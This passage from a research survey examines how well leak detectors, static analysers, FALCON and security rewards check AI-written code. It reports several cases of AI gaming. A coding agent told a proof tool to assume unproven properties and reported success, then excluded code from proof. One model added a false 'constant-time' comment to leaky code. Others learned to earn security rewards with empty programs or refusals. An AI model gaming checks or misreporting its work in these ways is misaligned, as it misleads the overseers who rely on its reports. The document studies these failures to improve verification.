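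Running the compiled code caught some failures that a reader of the source might have missed. One of Google's models returned a leaking table lookup unchanged except for a new comment describing it as constant-time. Another failure was in a comparison function that contained no "if" statement, but which the compiler turned into three conditional jumps. Microwalk examines the compiled program, so the comment didn't affect its result, and it could detect the jumps.

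### Newer agents that must pass two leak detectors

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project that used much stronger models, first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, as coding agents. The agents wrote cryptographic and networking software in SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical proof. A proof tool checked properties such as the absence of memory errors. It could not check timing, so Philipp also required the code to pass tests with Timecop and dudect. The agents' versions of AES, ML-KEM and two other families of algorithms passed.

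Philipp calls this code's timing behavior "validated, not proven" and says that no guarantee covers a leak the tools do not exercise. The project is evidence that agents can now write cryptography that satisfies two detectors. It had no separate test for leaks, so it does not show how much of that code still leaks.

The project did find a coverage gap in its functional tests. The agents' version of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme, had a routine that was correct only for the smallest parameter set. It passed the proof tool's checks, which covered only run-time errors, and the published test cases for that set. The test cases for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

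Philipp also found that an agent could pass a check without doing the work. When one could not prove some properties of its code, it told the proof tool to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against it. The agent then excluded code from the proof in many places instead. This problem is rare with leak detectors for human-written code, because their users normally want to know about the leaks.

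### Two checkers on the same Rust programs

Models can also make cryptographic mistakes unrelated to timing. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, compared two checkers on programs that call existing encryption libraries. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder to write programs using one of two encryption algorithms, with four prompt styles and ten samples of each combination. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled, and both checkers examined those.

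The first checker was CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which searches source code for patterns associated with known flaws. The second was a purpose-built checker with nine rules about cryptography misuse.

CodeQL reported two problems, both false alarms in the same program. The program created an array of zeros and then filled it with random bytes before using it. CodeQL did not follow the second step, so it reported a hard-coded value.

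The purpose-built checker flagged 32 of the 56 programs, and Elsayed and colleagues confirmed all its findings by hand. All 32 had a medium-severity problem. They stop abruptly if an encryption operation fails, so somebody might be able to crash them by sending malformed data. Only two also had a critical flaw. One contained a hard-coded key, and the other reused a nonce, a number that a program must use only once with each key because reuse can expose messages and allow forgeries.

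CodeQL missed both critical flaws, apparently for different reasons. Missing the nonce reuse was a model gap, since Elsayed and colleagues say that CodeQL lacks the cryptographic knowledge needed to analyze it. Missing the real hard-coded key looks more like a tool gap, because CodeQL does have a rule for hard-coded cryptographic values, which produced its two false alarms.

The purpose-built checker also misses flaws. Elsayed and colleagues translated 20 cases from an existing Java benchmark into Rust, 18 of them flawed and two secure. The checker found 14 of the 18 flaws and raised no false alarms. It missed the other four because the key or other fixed value was not written directly as a list of bytes in the place the rule checks. The 56 programs could contain more critical flaws of this kind, and agreement between the two checkers would not have ruled them out.

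The 240 programs may also be closer to 24 independent ones. Elsayed and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so the ten samples for each combination may be nearly identical. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. Its 20 programs that compiled were all the samples from two combinations, and no samples from the other six compiled.

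### Stopping the crash without solving the task

Many tests of AI security repairs begin with a proof of concept, an input known to crash the program. The simplest check reruns that input on the repaired program. In *PatchBench* (2026), 11 agents attempted 213 repair tasks of this kind. On average, 83.1% of their patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks when judged by the full set of security and behaviour tests.

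The simple check of rerunning only the original input was also a poor guide to which agent was best. Four agents stopped the crash in 96.2% to 98.1% of cases, but their rates of full success ranged from 42.3% to 59.2%.

Some of the difference comes from changes in behaviour rather than security flaws. Agents passed the behaviour tests only 63.4% of the time, so many patches stopped the crash but changed something else the program was supposed to do. Still, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that such a patch can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying vulnerability.

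### How FALCON tests a program

In *PatchBench*, the result of the check did not affect the patch. Le and colleagues studied what happens when a model keeps revising its code in response to a check. They built a checker for this, FALCON, which consists of an attacker, a faithfulness check and a verifier.

The attacker is a language model that writes short scripts, called probes. Each probe calls part of the program with a hostile input or in a specially prepared environment. For example, if a function should return files only from one folder, a probe might place a file containing a distinctive marker outside that folder and then try to retrieve it through the function. The attacker does not specify the correct result or classify the program as secure or insecure, and it has no access to the benchmark's own tests.

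The faithfulness check removes misleading probes, such as one that replaces the function it is supposed to test, or one that opens the forbidden file itself and then reports a leak. FALCON applies nine rules before a probe runs and three afterwards, which require evidence that the program under test caused the behaviour. In one set of experiments, the rules rejected 11.39% of 24,515 probes.

This step protects secure programs from being wrongly flagged as insecure. It does not help find flaws that the attacker missed, and each rejected probe leaves the program with one fewer test.

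The verifier then examines the record of each remaining run in up to three stages. The first looks for crashes caused by memory errors. The second applies 21 fixed detectors, one of which would flag the marker from the forbidden file. If neither stage finds a violation, a simple rule clears runs with no sign of suspicious behaviour. The third stage sends any run still unresolved to a language model, which judges the record without access to the program's source code.

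FALCON calls a program insecure if any run shows a violation. It calls the program secure if at least one probe passed the faithfulness check and no run showed a violation, so "secure" means only that these probes found no violation. If no probe passed the check, FALCON reports that it has no evidence.

FALCON also has a model gap. Its 21 detectors cover flaws such as leaked files, injected commands and weak encryption keys, but none checks for running times, branches or memory addresses that depend on a secret. So the early-exit password check would probably pass, however many probes the attacker wrote.

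### Four security signals in the same repair loop

Le and colleagues compared FALCON with three other security signals on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 programming tasks. The tasks cover 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and each has tests for both functionality and security. GPT-5.4-mini had up to five attempts at each task to write a program that satisfied the signal. The model could not see the benchmark's tests, and none of the four signals used them.

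Two of the alternatives used GPT-5.4-mini. In one, the model judged the source code against a list of security criteria. In the other, it wrote complete security tests, including the expected outputs, and a program failed if its output did not match them. The last alternative was CodeQL. FALCON also used GPT-5.4-mini, as both its attacker and the judge in its third stage, so it did not have the advantage of a stronger model.

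The table shows how many percentage points each signal's own pass rate rose between the first round and the fifth, and how much the share of programs passing both kinds of hidden test (Func-Sec@1) changed. The last column gives the hidden-test results as numbers of tasks.

| Security signal | Change in its own pass rate | Change in held-out Func-Sec@1 | Tasks passed out of 119, first and last round |
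|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 | 73, then 103 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 | 73, then 81 |
| Model judging source code | +16.0 | 0 | 72, then 72 |
| Model-written tests | +11.8 | −1.7 | 73, then 71 |

All four signals showed progress, but only FALCON and CodeQL improved the results on the hidden tests. A developer who looked only at the signals would have thought the model judging source code was about three times as helpful as CodeQL.

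The loss of 1.7 points with model-written tests is only two tasks, which could easily be chance, so it does not show that this kind of feedback made the code worse. FALCON's gain of 30 tasks is much too large to dismiss as chance, and 24 of them came with the first revision.

Feedback can also change programs without changing the total number of successes. When the model judged source code, the number of successful programs rose from 16 to 22 in Python but fell by four in C++ and two in Go, leaving the total unchanged.

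### Why a signal can rise when the code does not improve

Le and colleagues consider these results consistent with overoptimisation. The model may have revised insecure programs until the signal no longer detected their flaws, but false alarms can produce the same pattern. If a judge wrongly rejects a secure program and the model rewrites it until the judge accepts it, the signal's pass rate rises, but the hidden tests show no improvement because the program was already secure.

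This probably matters for the model judging source code. In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues compared several verifiers' verdicts with CWEval's known answers. They tested two models related to GPT-5.4-mini in this role, but not GPT-5.4-mini itself. The table shows how often each verifier was wrong.

| Verifier | Missed flaws | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON, first two stages | 2.62% | 2.33% | 97.54% |
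| FALCON, all stages with GPT-5-mini | 0.17% | 2.73% | 98.68% |
| GPT-5.2 judging the record of a run | 0.18% | 23.92% | 87.99% |
| GPT-5.2 judging source code | 28.05% | 50.43% | 61.16% |
| GPT-5-mini judging source code | 29.92% | 51.01% | 60.00% |
| CodeQL | 66.42% | 17.95% | 56.68% |

Both language models rejected about half of the secure cases when they judged source code. If GPT-5.4-mini behaved similarly, many of the 19 additional programs it accepted by the fifth round may already have been secure. We can't tell from the repair experiment how many were secure from the start and how many still had a flaw.

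CodeQL missed about two thirds of the flaws in this comparison, but its feedback still led to a modest improvement. A check with many false negatives can be useful for repair if enough of its warnings are right, but a lack of warnings is only weak evidence that the code is secure.

GPT-5.2 was much more accurate when it read a record of what a program did than when it had to work this out from the source code, which supports the idea behind FALCON. FALCON's deterministic stages improved accuracy further, mainly by avoiding false alarms.

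FALCON's miss rate of 0.17% measures only how often the verifier misjudged runs on inputs from CWEval. Le and colleagues supplied those inputs, so the attacker did not have to find one that would expose the flaw. In ordinary use, FALCON will also miss every flaw that none of its probes triggers.

### How far the repair result can be trusted

Le and colleagues tested their own tool, FALCON, against alternatives they had set up themselves. Another team might have written better criteria for the model judging source code or chosen different CodeQL rules. Le and colleagues say they wrote FALCON's detectors from MITRE's descriptions of each weakness and did not adjust them to fit the benchmark results.

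The comparison also changes two things at once. FALCON's verdicts were more accurate, and its feedback was more specific, since the model received a working attack and a record of what happened. A warning about a line of code might be less useful even if it were equally accurate, so we can't tell how much each advantage contributed.

Of the signals, FALCON is the most similar to the hidden tests, because both run the program on hostile inputs and look at what it does. This is a sensible way to measure security, but both can miss the same flaws. CWEval also has a limited number of inputs for each task, so a program that passes may still fail on another input.

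FALCON's gains were similar on a second benchmark, SecCodeBench-V2, where the success rates of three models rose by 22.5 to 24.0 points. They were much smaller on SusVibes, whose 186 tasks require an agent to edit an existing Python project. The share of GPT-5.4's patches that met the security standard rose from 20.25% to 25.27%, averaged over three agent systems. The other three models gained 3.2 to 4.8 points.

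On SusVibes, which is closer to ordinary software work, about three quarters of GPT-5.4's patches still failed the benchmark's security standard after up to five rounds with FALCON. Le and colleagues do not say how many of these patches FALCON had accepted and how many it had flagged but the agent had failed to repair. The small gain could therefore be due to missed flaws, difficult repairs or both.

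### More probes expose more programs

Le and colleagues measured a coverage gap most directly by changing the number of probes. They took programs that GPT-5.4 had written for the 119 CWEval tasks and asked an attacker, also GPT-5.4, for different numbers of probes, while keeping the verifier the same. The table shows how many programs had at least one run that the verifier judged insecure.

| Probes requested per task | Average number produced | Programs flagged | Share of the 119 tasks |
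|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 24 | 20.17% |
| 2–5 | 3.95 | 32 | 26.89% |
| 5–10 | 7.57 | 43 | 36.13% |
| 10–20 | 14.69 | 48 | 40.34% |

Twice as many programs failed with the largest budget as with a single probe. If all 48 had real flaws, a check with one probe would have passed at least half of them. The repair experiments used five to ten probes for each part of the program under test. In this table, checks with that budget flagged five fewer programs than checks with the largest budget.

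Some of the increase could come from false alarms, because each extra probe gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. The verifier wrongly flagged about 2.7% of secure cases when GPT-5-mini was its third stage. If that rate applied here and the mistakes were independent, about a third of secure programs would be flagged at least once in 15 runs, which would be enough to explain the whole increase. Mistakes on the same program are probably related, so the effect should be smaller, but Le and colleagues do not report how many of the 48 programs were actually insecure.

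In the repair experiments, CWEval's tests rejected 45 of GPT-5.4's 119 first attempts, counting those that failed only the functional tests. If the programs here were similar, at least three of the 48 that FALCON flagged would have passed CWEval's tests. Those three would be either false alarms or flaws that CWEval missed.

Another part of the experiment suggests that many of the findings were real. Le and colleagues told the attacker to look for one type of weakness, chosen at random from the wrong types for that task. The attacker produced almost as many probes (3.65 per task, down from 3.95), but the share of flagged programs fell from 26.89% to 16.81%. If the findings were mostly random mistakes by the verifier, that share should have changed little.

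The attacker's ability mattered as well as the number of probes requested. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, flagged 14.29% of programs with one probe and 16.81% when asked for 5 to 10. Asking it for 10 to 20 produced more probes but did not raise the share of programs flagged. A developer using only that attacker might have concluded that more testing was pointless, although GPT-5.4 flagged more than twice as many programs with the same request.

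Some flaws were also much harder to reach than others, and some programs failed only after many attempts. A single GPT-5.4 probe flagged half of the 48 programs. If every program had the same 50% chance of failing each probe, four probes would have flagged about 45 of them, but they flagged only 32. The number of flagged programs was still rising at the largest budget, so the experiment gives no upper limit on how many flawed programs the probes missed.

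## Experiments in training code models on a security reward

A security check in a repair loop affects one program at a time and leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so a check's mistakes can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Le and colleagues trained the same two models with six different security rewards, then compared the results on tests that none of the rewards used.

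The models were Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B, which have about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both are small and old by late-2026 standards. The programming tasks came from SecCodePLT+, a benchmark covering 17 types of security weakness, with 655 tasks for training and 164 held out. Half of the reward was the share of unit tests a program passed, and the other half was a security score. The six settings differed only in how they computed that score, and each ran with three random seeds. The measure on the held-out tasks was Func-Sec@1, which here required a program to pass both the benchmark's own unit tests and its safety tests.

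### Three ways to score security

One of the security scores came from REAL, a system that Yao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). REAL uses a static analyser to look for a path by which untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without first being made safe. A program scores 1 if the analyser finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues designed the analyser to catch as many flaws as possible, even if that meant some false alarms, but it relies on rules of thumb and covers only certain types of weakness.

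The second score came from a trained model. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, taught a language model to judge code in steps, which are roughly the blocks between blank lines. For each step, the model estimates the probability that the code is safe and the probability that it is vulnerable, and subtracts the second from the first. The result lies between −1 and 1. To score a whole program, SecCodePRM takes a weighted average in which a step with score r has a weight proportional to

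exp(−r / τ),

where τ is a constant that sets how heavily the riskiest steps count. Suppose a program has two steps, with scores of 0.9 and −0.8. A plain average would be 0.05, which looks harmless. With τ = 1, the risky step gets about 85% of the weight and the program scores −0.54.

Many of the training labels for SecCodePRM came from pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired. The steps that the repair changed are labeled vulnerable in the flawed version, and every step in the repaired version is labeled secure. This assumes that the repair worked. In Deng and colleagues' study of side-channel patches, 12 of 165 repairs did not remove the intended leak, and a model trained on pairs like those would learn to classify code that still leaks as secure.

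Yu and colleagues used their model to detect flaws and to choose among possible continuations of a program. They suggested it would also suit reinforcement learning, and Le and colleagues used it for that.

The third score came from FALCON, which runs hostile scripts called probes against the program and checks what happens. The other three settings averaged two scores. The table shows the held-out results.

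| Security reward | Func-Sec@1, 3B model | Func-Sec@1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |

Le and colleagues give the results for the two FALCON combinations as unlabeled pairs, so the table is based on the assumption that REAL comes first, as it does elsewhere in their paper.

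FALCON leads REAL by about 17 tasks with the 3B model and 19 with the 7B model. Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. For example, adding REAL to FALCON gained fewer than four tasks at 7B. Of the two methods combined with FALCON, the one that helped more at 3B helped less at 7B, so there is little reason to prefer either.

Combining REAL with SecCodePRM did not help. Earlier research found that using several reward models together can reduce overoptimisation if the training is cautious about answers on which they disagree. A plain average is less cautious, since a high score from one check can make up for a low score from the other. The two checks may also miss the same flaws, because both judge source code without running it and some of SecCodePRM's labels came from static analysers.

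### The reward kept rising while the held-out score fell

In each of the six settings, the reward used for training rose. With the 3B model, however, the held-out score eventually fell when REAL or SecCodePRM was the only security reward, even as the training reward kept rising. Le and colleagues call this consistent with overoptimisation.

Memorisation could produce a similar pattern. Training went through the 655 tasks fifty times, and a model that had begun to memorise them might improve on them and get worse elsewhere, even with a perfect security check. The training reward is measured on those tasks and the held-out score on 164 others, so the two curves differ in both the tasks and the check. Running REAL on the held-out programs too would separate the two explanations. If REAL's results on those programs kept improving while the safety tests got worse, the problem would lie in REAL.

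The FALCON runs make it less likely that memorisation is the whole explanation. They used the same tasks, number of passes and functional reward, but kept a higher held-out score. Their models also stayed closer to the original model in KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same text.

### A reward for finding nothing

FALCON gives full security credit whenever its check finds no violation, and it tests every version of the model's code with the same inputs. Its reward shares both features with a clean report from a dynamic leakage detector.

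A program gets the security credit even when no probe produced usable evidence, because Le and colleagues did not want to penalize correct code for false alarms. As a result, a program that fails every unit test but triggers no violation earns 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has a detected flaw.

The training method, GRPO, rewards each program relative to the others in a group of eight written for the same task. If FALCON finds no violation in any of them, all eight get the same 0.5 for security. The security scores then cancel out, and what the model learns from that task depends only on the unit tests.

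Training on unit tests alone can make code less secure. Yao and colleagues trained a 7B model this way on SafeSQL, a set of database query tasks. Of 85 programs, the number that passed their unit tests rose from 55 to 74, but the number that the team's analyser accepted fell from 75 to 5. False alarms may explain part of this drop, but probably not most of it, given its size. The damage should be smaller for FALCON, because the model still receives penalties on other tasks and can apply what it learns from them.

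The probes never changed during training. Writing new ones for every program would have taken a lot of compute, so a separate model, Qwen3-8B, read solutions from the untrained models and wrote one set of probes for each task. Training made fifty passes with eight programs per task in each, so each set of probes tested about 400 programs, for a total of 262,000 across all tasks. This is like running Microwalk on the same sixteen inputs after every change to a library.

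Le and colleagues warn that reusing probes may limit coverage or encourage specialisation. A model could learn to withstand the attacks it meets in training without removing the underlying weakness. Qwen3-8B wrote the probes after reading the untrained models' solutions, so they may also become less relevant if training changes the mistakes a model makes.

FALCON still did better than both of the other rewards. The models can't have achieved this just by specialising to the exact probes, because the held-out tasks were new and had their own tests. They must have learned something about security that carried over. But the experiment had no comparison run with fresh probes, so it does not show how much better the models could have become.

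FALCON may have succeeded partly because it rarely penalised secure code. On CWEval, its fixed rules wrongly flagged only 2.33% of secure cases, though Le and colleagues did not include REAL's analyser in that test. As in the repair experiments, some of FALCON's lead could also come from its resemblance to the held-out tests.

### Two papers with opposite results

Yao and colleagues had already compared two security rewards on the same benchmark. One was REAL, and the other was the benchmark's safety tests, which Le and colleagues later used as the held-out measure. With a 7B model, 61.59% of programs passed both the functional and the security checks after training with REAL, compared with 31.71% after training with the safety tests.

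The security check in that comparison was REAL's own analyser, which had also supplied the reward. So a model trained with REAL was scored by the same check it had been trained on, unlike a model trained with the safety tests. On the SafeSQL tasks, the 3B and 7B models trained with REAL both reached a perfect security score. This means the analyser found no flaws in their programs, but the programs could still have had flaws that it didn't detect.

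The two papers' results for REAL can be compared because both papers used Qwen2.5-Coder models trained on the same 655 tasks and tested on the same 164.

| Model trained with REAL | Passed unit tests and REAL's analyser (Yao and colleagues) | Passed unit tests and safety tests (Le and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 60.37% | 38.75% |
| 7B | 61.59% | 57.13% |

The gap at 3B is about 35 tasks. The papers used different training algorithms and perhaps different amounts of training, so not all 35 should be treated as flaws that the analyser missed. But the comparison shows how much a reported success rate can depend on who measures it.

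In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, the 7B model trained with REAL passed the unit tests on 75.61% of tasks, against 63.41% for the one trained with safety tests. This advantage did not depend on REAL's analyser. Yao and colleagues preferred program analysis because handwritten security tests have limited coverage. The same criticism applies to the held-out scores of Le and colleagues, where some of the programs counted as secure probably have flaws that the safety tests never trigger.

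### Empty programs that count as secure

A security reward can fail even if the check misses nothing. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded models only for security, and a model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. In response, they added unit tests to the reward and gave −1 to code that would not run.

They later measured the effect of leaving out the unit-test reward. A model with only half a billion parameters satisfied the analyser on 152 of the 164 held-out tasks but passed the unit tests on only 12. The 7B model still passed the unit tests on 34.15% of tasks, slightly more than before training but far fewer than the 75.61% it reached with both rewards.

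The analyser was right that the empty programs contain no injection flaw. The mistake was in the reward, which left out whether the code worked. Adding test inputs can help with a coverage gap, but not with empty programs, because they have no injection flaw for an input to expose.

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, had the same problem while training models to write secure Python and refuse requests for malicious code. Their security check was CodeGuru, a static analyser from Amazon. At first, a response earned 1 if it broke no rules and 0 otherwise, and models learned that they could always earn 1 by writing no code. Liu and colleagues then gave full credit on secure coding tasks only to responses that contained code. A refusal earned 0.8, because models need to refuse some requests and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

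This still leaves an incentive to refuse. If a model has probability p of writing code that CodeGuru accepts, its average reward for writing the code is p, which is higher than the reward for refusing only if p is above 0.8. A model with a 70% chance of success would therefore get more reward on average by refusing. Liu and colleagues counter this with other training tasks that reward working code and helpful answers, and they report that their final model refuses harmless requests less often than before.

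PurpCode also shows how a check's blind spots can affect the choice of training tasks. Liu and colleagues collected 91,974 pieces of possibly vulnerable code, kept the 7,288 in which CodeGuru confirmed a problem, and used these to write prompts likely to produce similar flaws. Many of the discarded pieces may have been harmless or wrongly labelled. But the filter would also have discarded any piece whose real flaw CodeGuru could not detect, giving the model less practice with flaws that the reward would also miss.

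SecCoderX, the system in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, has no unit tests in its reward, because writing them for 24,000 prompts would be too expensive. It instead encourages the trained model to stay close to the answer it would have given before training. The reward is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast).

Here r_fmt is 1 if the answer is formatted as code, and r_vul is 2 if the vulnerability detector accepts the program and 0 otherwise. r_len is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original answer, −0.5 if it is somewhat shorter than that, and −2 if it has lost more than half its lines or grown too long. r_ast measures how similar the program's structure is to the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

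An empty program that the detector accepts would score 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3 if it shares no structure with the original. A flawed program of normal length scores 2, and a secure one with nearly the original structure can score almost 8. The model therefore scores higher by leaving a flaw in place than by deleting the code.

The safeguard may not have been what prevented empty code, since functionality rose by 0.82 percentage points when the researchers removed the length term. Security fell by 5.73 points. They suggest that the term improves security by keeping the model's search for a secure version close to its original program. Removing the structure term, however, reduced functionality by 5.55 points.

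Similarity to an earlier answer is only a proxy for working code. On CWEval, which runs tests, the 7B model's combined score for security and functionality rose from 32.91% to 34.31%. On a second benchmark, where a language model judged functionality, the combined score rose from 31.98% to 37.32%. The reward also has a model gap, because SecCoderX gives its detector the type of weakness to look for in each task. A program that avoids that weakness but contains another could receive the full reward.

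*SecureCodeRL* weights functionality at 0.6 and security at 0.4 in its reward, and measures security with Bandit, a static analyser for Python. To help weak models get started, it gives partial credit for valid syntax, for running without an error and for printing something. A pilot tested four versions of a model on 20 prompts each, and Bandit found no problems in any program. All four versions therefore had the same security score, so it could not affect their ranking.

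Many of those programs could not run. One version wrote valid Python for only 15% of the prompts and still got a perfect security score. Every version averaged a total reward of 0.40 or 0.41, so nearly all of it came from the 0.4 available for security.

An earlier benchmark in the same paper shows the pattern across three larger models. The more often a model passed all the tests, the worse its security record was.

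| Model | Passed all tests | No security findings | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 14.3% | 96.3% | 83.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 7.6% | 99.5% | 48.9% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 1.3% | 99.7% | 20.2% |

An analyser finds little to flag in broken programs, so these figures are almost useless for judging which model writes more secure software. A reward based on them would favour the least capable model.

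### How often training tasks accept wrong code

The unit tests that rule out empty programs are also incomplete. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept a wrong solution. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The audit covers functional correctness, not security.

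When Claude Sonnet 4 searched for wrong patches that would pass, it found at least one for 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found at least one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models could see part of the correct fix. Without seeing it, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches for 32.0% of the tasks.

The tests were the same each time, so the increase from 22.4% to 57.8% came from using a different model to search. A low rate with one model is therefore weak evidence that a set of tests is sound, since a better model might produce a higher rate.

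Rajan counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, so some patches counted as wrong could be reasonable alternatives. When only differences on inputs described in the bug report counted, the rates of wrong patches were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

The audit also suggests that models submit wrong patches much less often than the tests would allow. It examined 873 solutions that the developers of an open coding agent had kept as training data because they passed the tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on the public benchmark DeepSWE, the figure was 0.9%. These rates are lower bounds and come from different tasks, but they measure what models submitted in ordinary use, whereas the 57.8% comes from a model instructed to look for wrong answers.

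Rewarding some wrong programs does not necessarily produce a worse model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two versions of a 1.5B-parameter model trained on 250 short programming tasks, one using the original tests (about three per task) and the other using about 105 generated tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

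Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. The researchers conclude that training mostly rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the weak tests. They do not claim that this holds for larger models or longer training. The finding also may not apply to security, since their two sets of tests checked the same thing, one more thoroughly than the other. REAL and the safety tests detect flaws in quite different ways, so a model has more room to satisfy one and fail the other.

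### Leakage detectors as a training signal

None of these projects used a side-channel leakage detector as the reward. A search of research preprints found no study that had used one in reinforcement learning. The search was not exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist, particularly inside a company.

People have used leakage detectors to decide which AI-written code to keep, without changing the model's parameters. Tol and Sunar used Microwalk to accept or reject repairs, and used three other tools in a similar way for Spectre, a leak that occurs when a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them too early. GPT-4 produced acceptable repairs for 97% of the 33 leaks across both parts of the study, for a total of $1.34. In Philipp's later project, coding agents had to write cryptographic code that passed Timecop and dudect.

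Tol and Sunar expect their system to improve as the detectors do. That expectation is reasonable when a detector is used to choose among a few repairs. It is an open question whether it would hold after the same detector had been used to reward hundreds of thousands of programs in training.

Detector speed could be an obstacle to that experiment. Microwalk averaged 17.5 minutes per patch when Deng and colleagues tested it on real libraries. At that rate, one machine would take almost nine years to check as many programs as Le and colleagues generated in one training run. A taint tracker such as ctgrind, which took less than two seconds per operation in tests by Geimer and colleagues, would need about six days. Researchers could split either job among many machines, so a fast detector is already practical.

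Preparing the tasks would probably take more work. Someone has to decide which inputs are secret in every task, and Microwalk also needs an input template for each function it tests. The reward would also need good functional tests, because a cryptographic function that does nothing has no secret-dependent branches or memory accesses, so every leakage detector would correctly find no leak in it.

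## How selection and training change the effect of a missed flaw

Microwalk-CI and FALCON's training reward both pass code that has no findings, so code with a missed flaw gets the same result as secure code. This similarity is the main reason to think that experience with leakage detectors could teach us about security checks on AI-written code.

A leak that a detector misses stays in one library, and the clean report does not make the next library more likely to have the same leak. But training an AI model can spread a missed flaw to later programs, which then go through the same check.

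### An example of repeated selection

Suppose a model writes a large batch of programs for one task. In this invented example, 70% of the programs are secure, 22.5% have a leak that a detector reports, and 7.5% have a leak that it misses. The detector raises no false alarms. If a developer discards every program it flags, 77.5% of the batch remains, and 7.5 / 77.5, or 9.7%, of the remaining programs leak, down from 30% in the full batch.

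Now suppose the developer also runs functional tests, and 80% of the programs with a missed leak pass them but only 60% of the secure programs do. This could happen because secure code is often harder to write. For example, a constant-time comparison takes more care than one that stops at the first wrong letter. Secure programs that pass both checks then make up 42% of the batch and leaky ones 6%, so 12.5% of the accepted programs leak.

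If the next batch contains secure and leaky programs in the same proportions as the accepted ones, the developer can repeat the process. Each round multiplies the ratio of leaky to secure programs by 80/60, so after k rounds the ratio is

(7.5 / 70) · (4/3)^k.

After five rounds, about 31% of the accepted programs leak. This is slightly more than before anyone used the detector, yet the detector reports no leaks in any of them. The outcome depends on which kind of program does better on the functional tests:

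| Share of accepted programs that leak | Leaky code passes more often (80% against 60%) | Equal pass rates | Leaky code passes less often (60% against 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Detector only | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Detector and functional tests, one round | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| Five rounds | 31.1% | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Ten rounds | 65.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% |

An incomplete detector therefore removes the leaks it can detect and then has no further effect. The share of missed leaks grows only if something else favours the programs that contain them, as functional tests and false alarms can. If the pass rates were equal but the detector wrongly rejected 10% of the secure programs in every round, 15.4% of the accepted programs would leak after five rounds.

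Experiments have produced results like those in each of the first two columns. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on unit tests alone, their analyser accepted far fewer of its programs, so the unit tests apparently favoured flawed code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, however, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training.

Unlike in this example, real training changes a model's behavior gradually, and a trained model can write kinds of programs that were not in the first batch.

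### Flaws that a check misses every time

The example also assumes that the detector always misses the same leaks. Suppose instead that every leaky program has a 25% chance of getting past the detector in each round, whatever kind of leak it has. The miss rate on the first batch is the same as before, and so is the result of the first round, with 12.5% of the accepted programs leaking. But a leak now has to get past the detector by chance in each of the five rounds, so only about 0.2% of the accepted programs leak at the end, instead of 31%.

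In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in training. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and deliberately introduced errors into the program that marked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly affected final performance. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format again only slowed training, because the models learned to avoid that format, but consistently accepting certain wrong answers did lasting damage.

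In one test, the marking program accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about the fiftieth training step it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so training put little pressure on the models to become more exact. In another test, the program accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model still did mostly correct arithmetic but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

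The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. One marking rule led to a collapse, while another that accepted more wrong answers led only to a plateau. A low miss rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a check will work well as a reward. But these experiments used simple triggers that a model could easily learn. It may be much harder for a model to learn which inputs a security check never tests.

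### Earlier research on proxies

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher.

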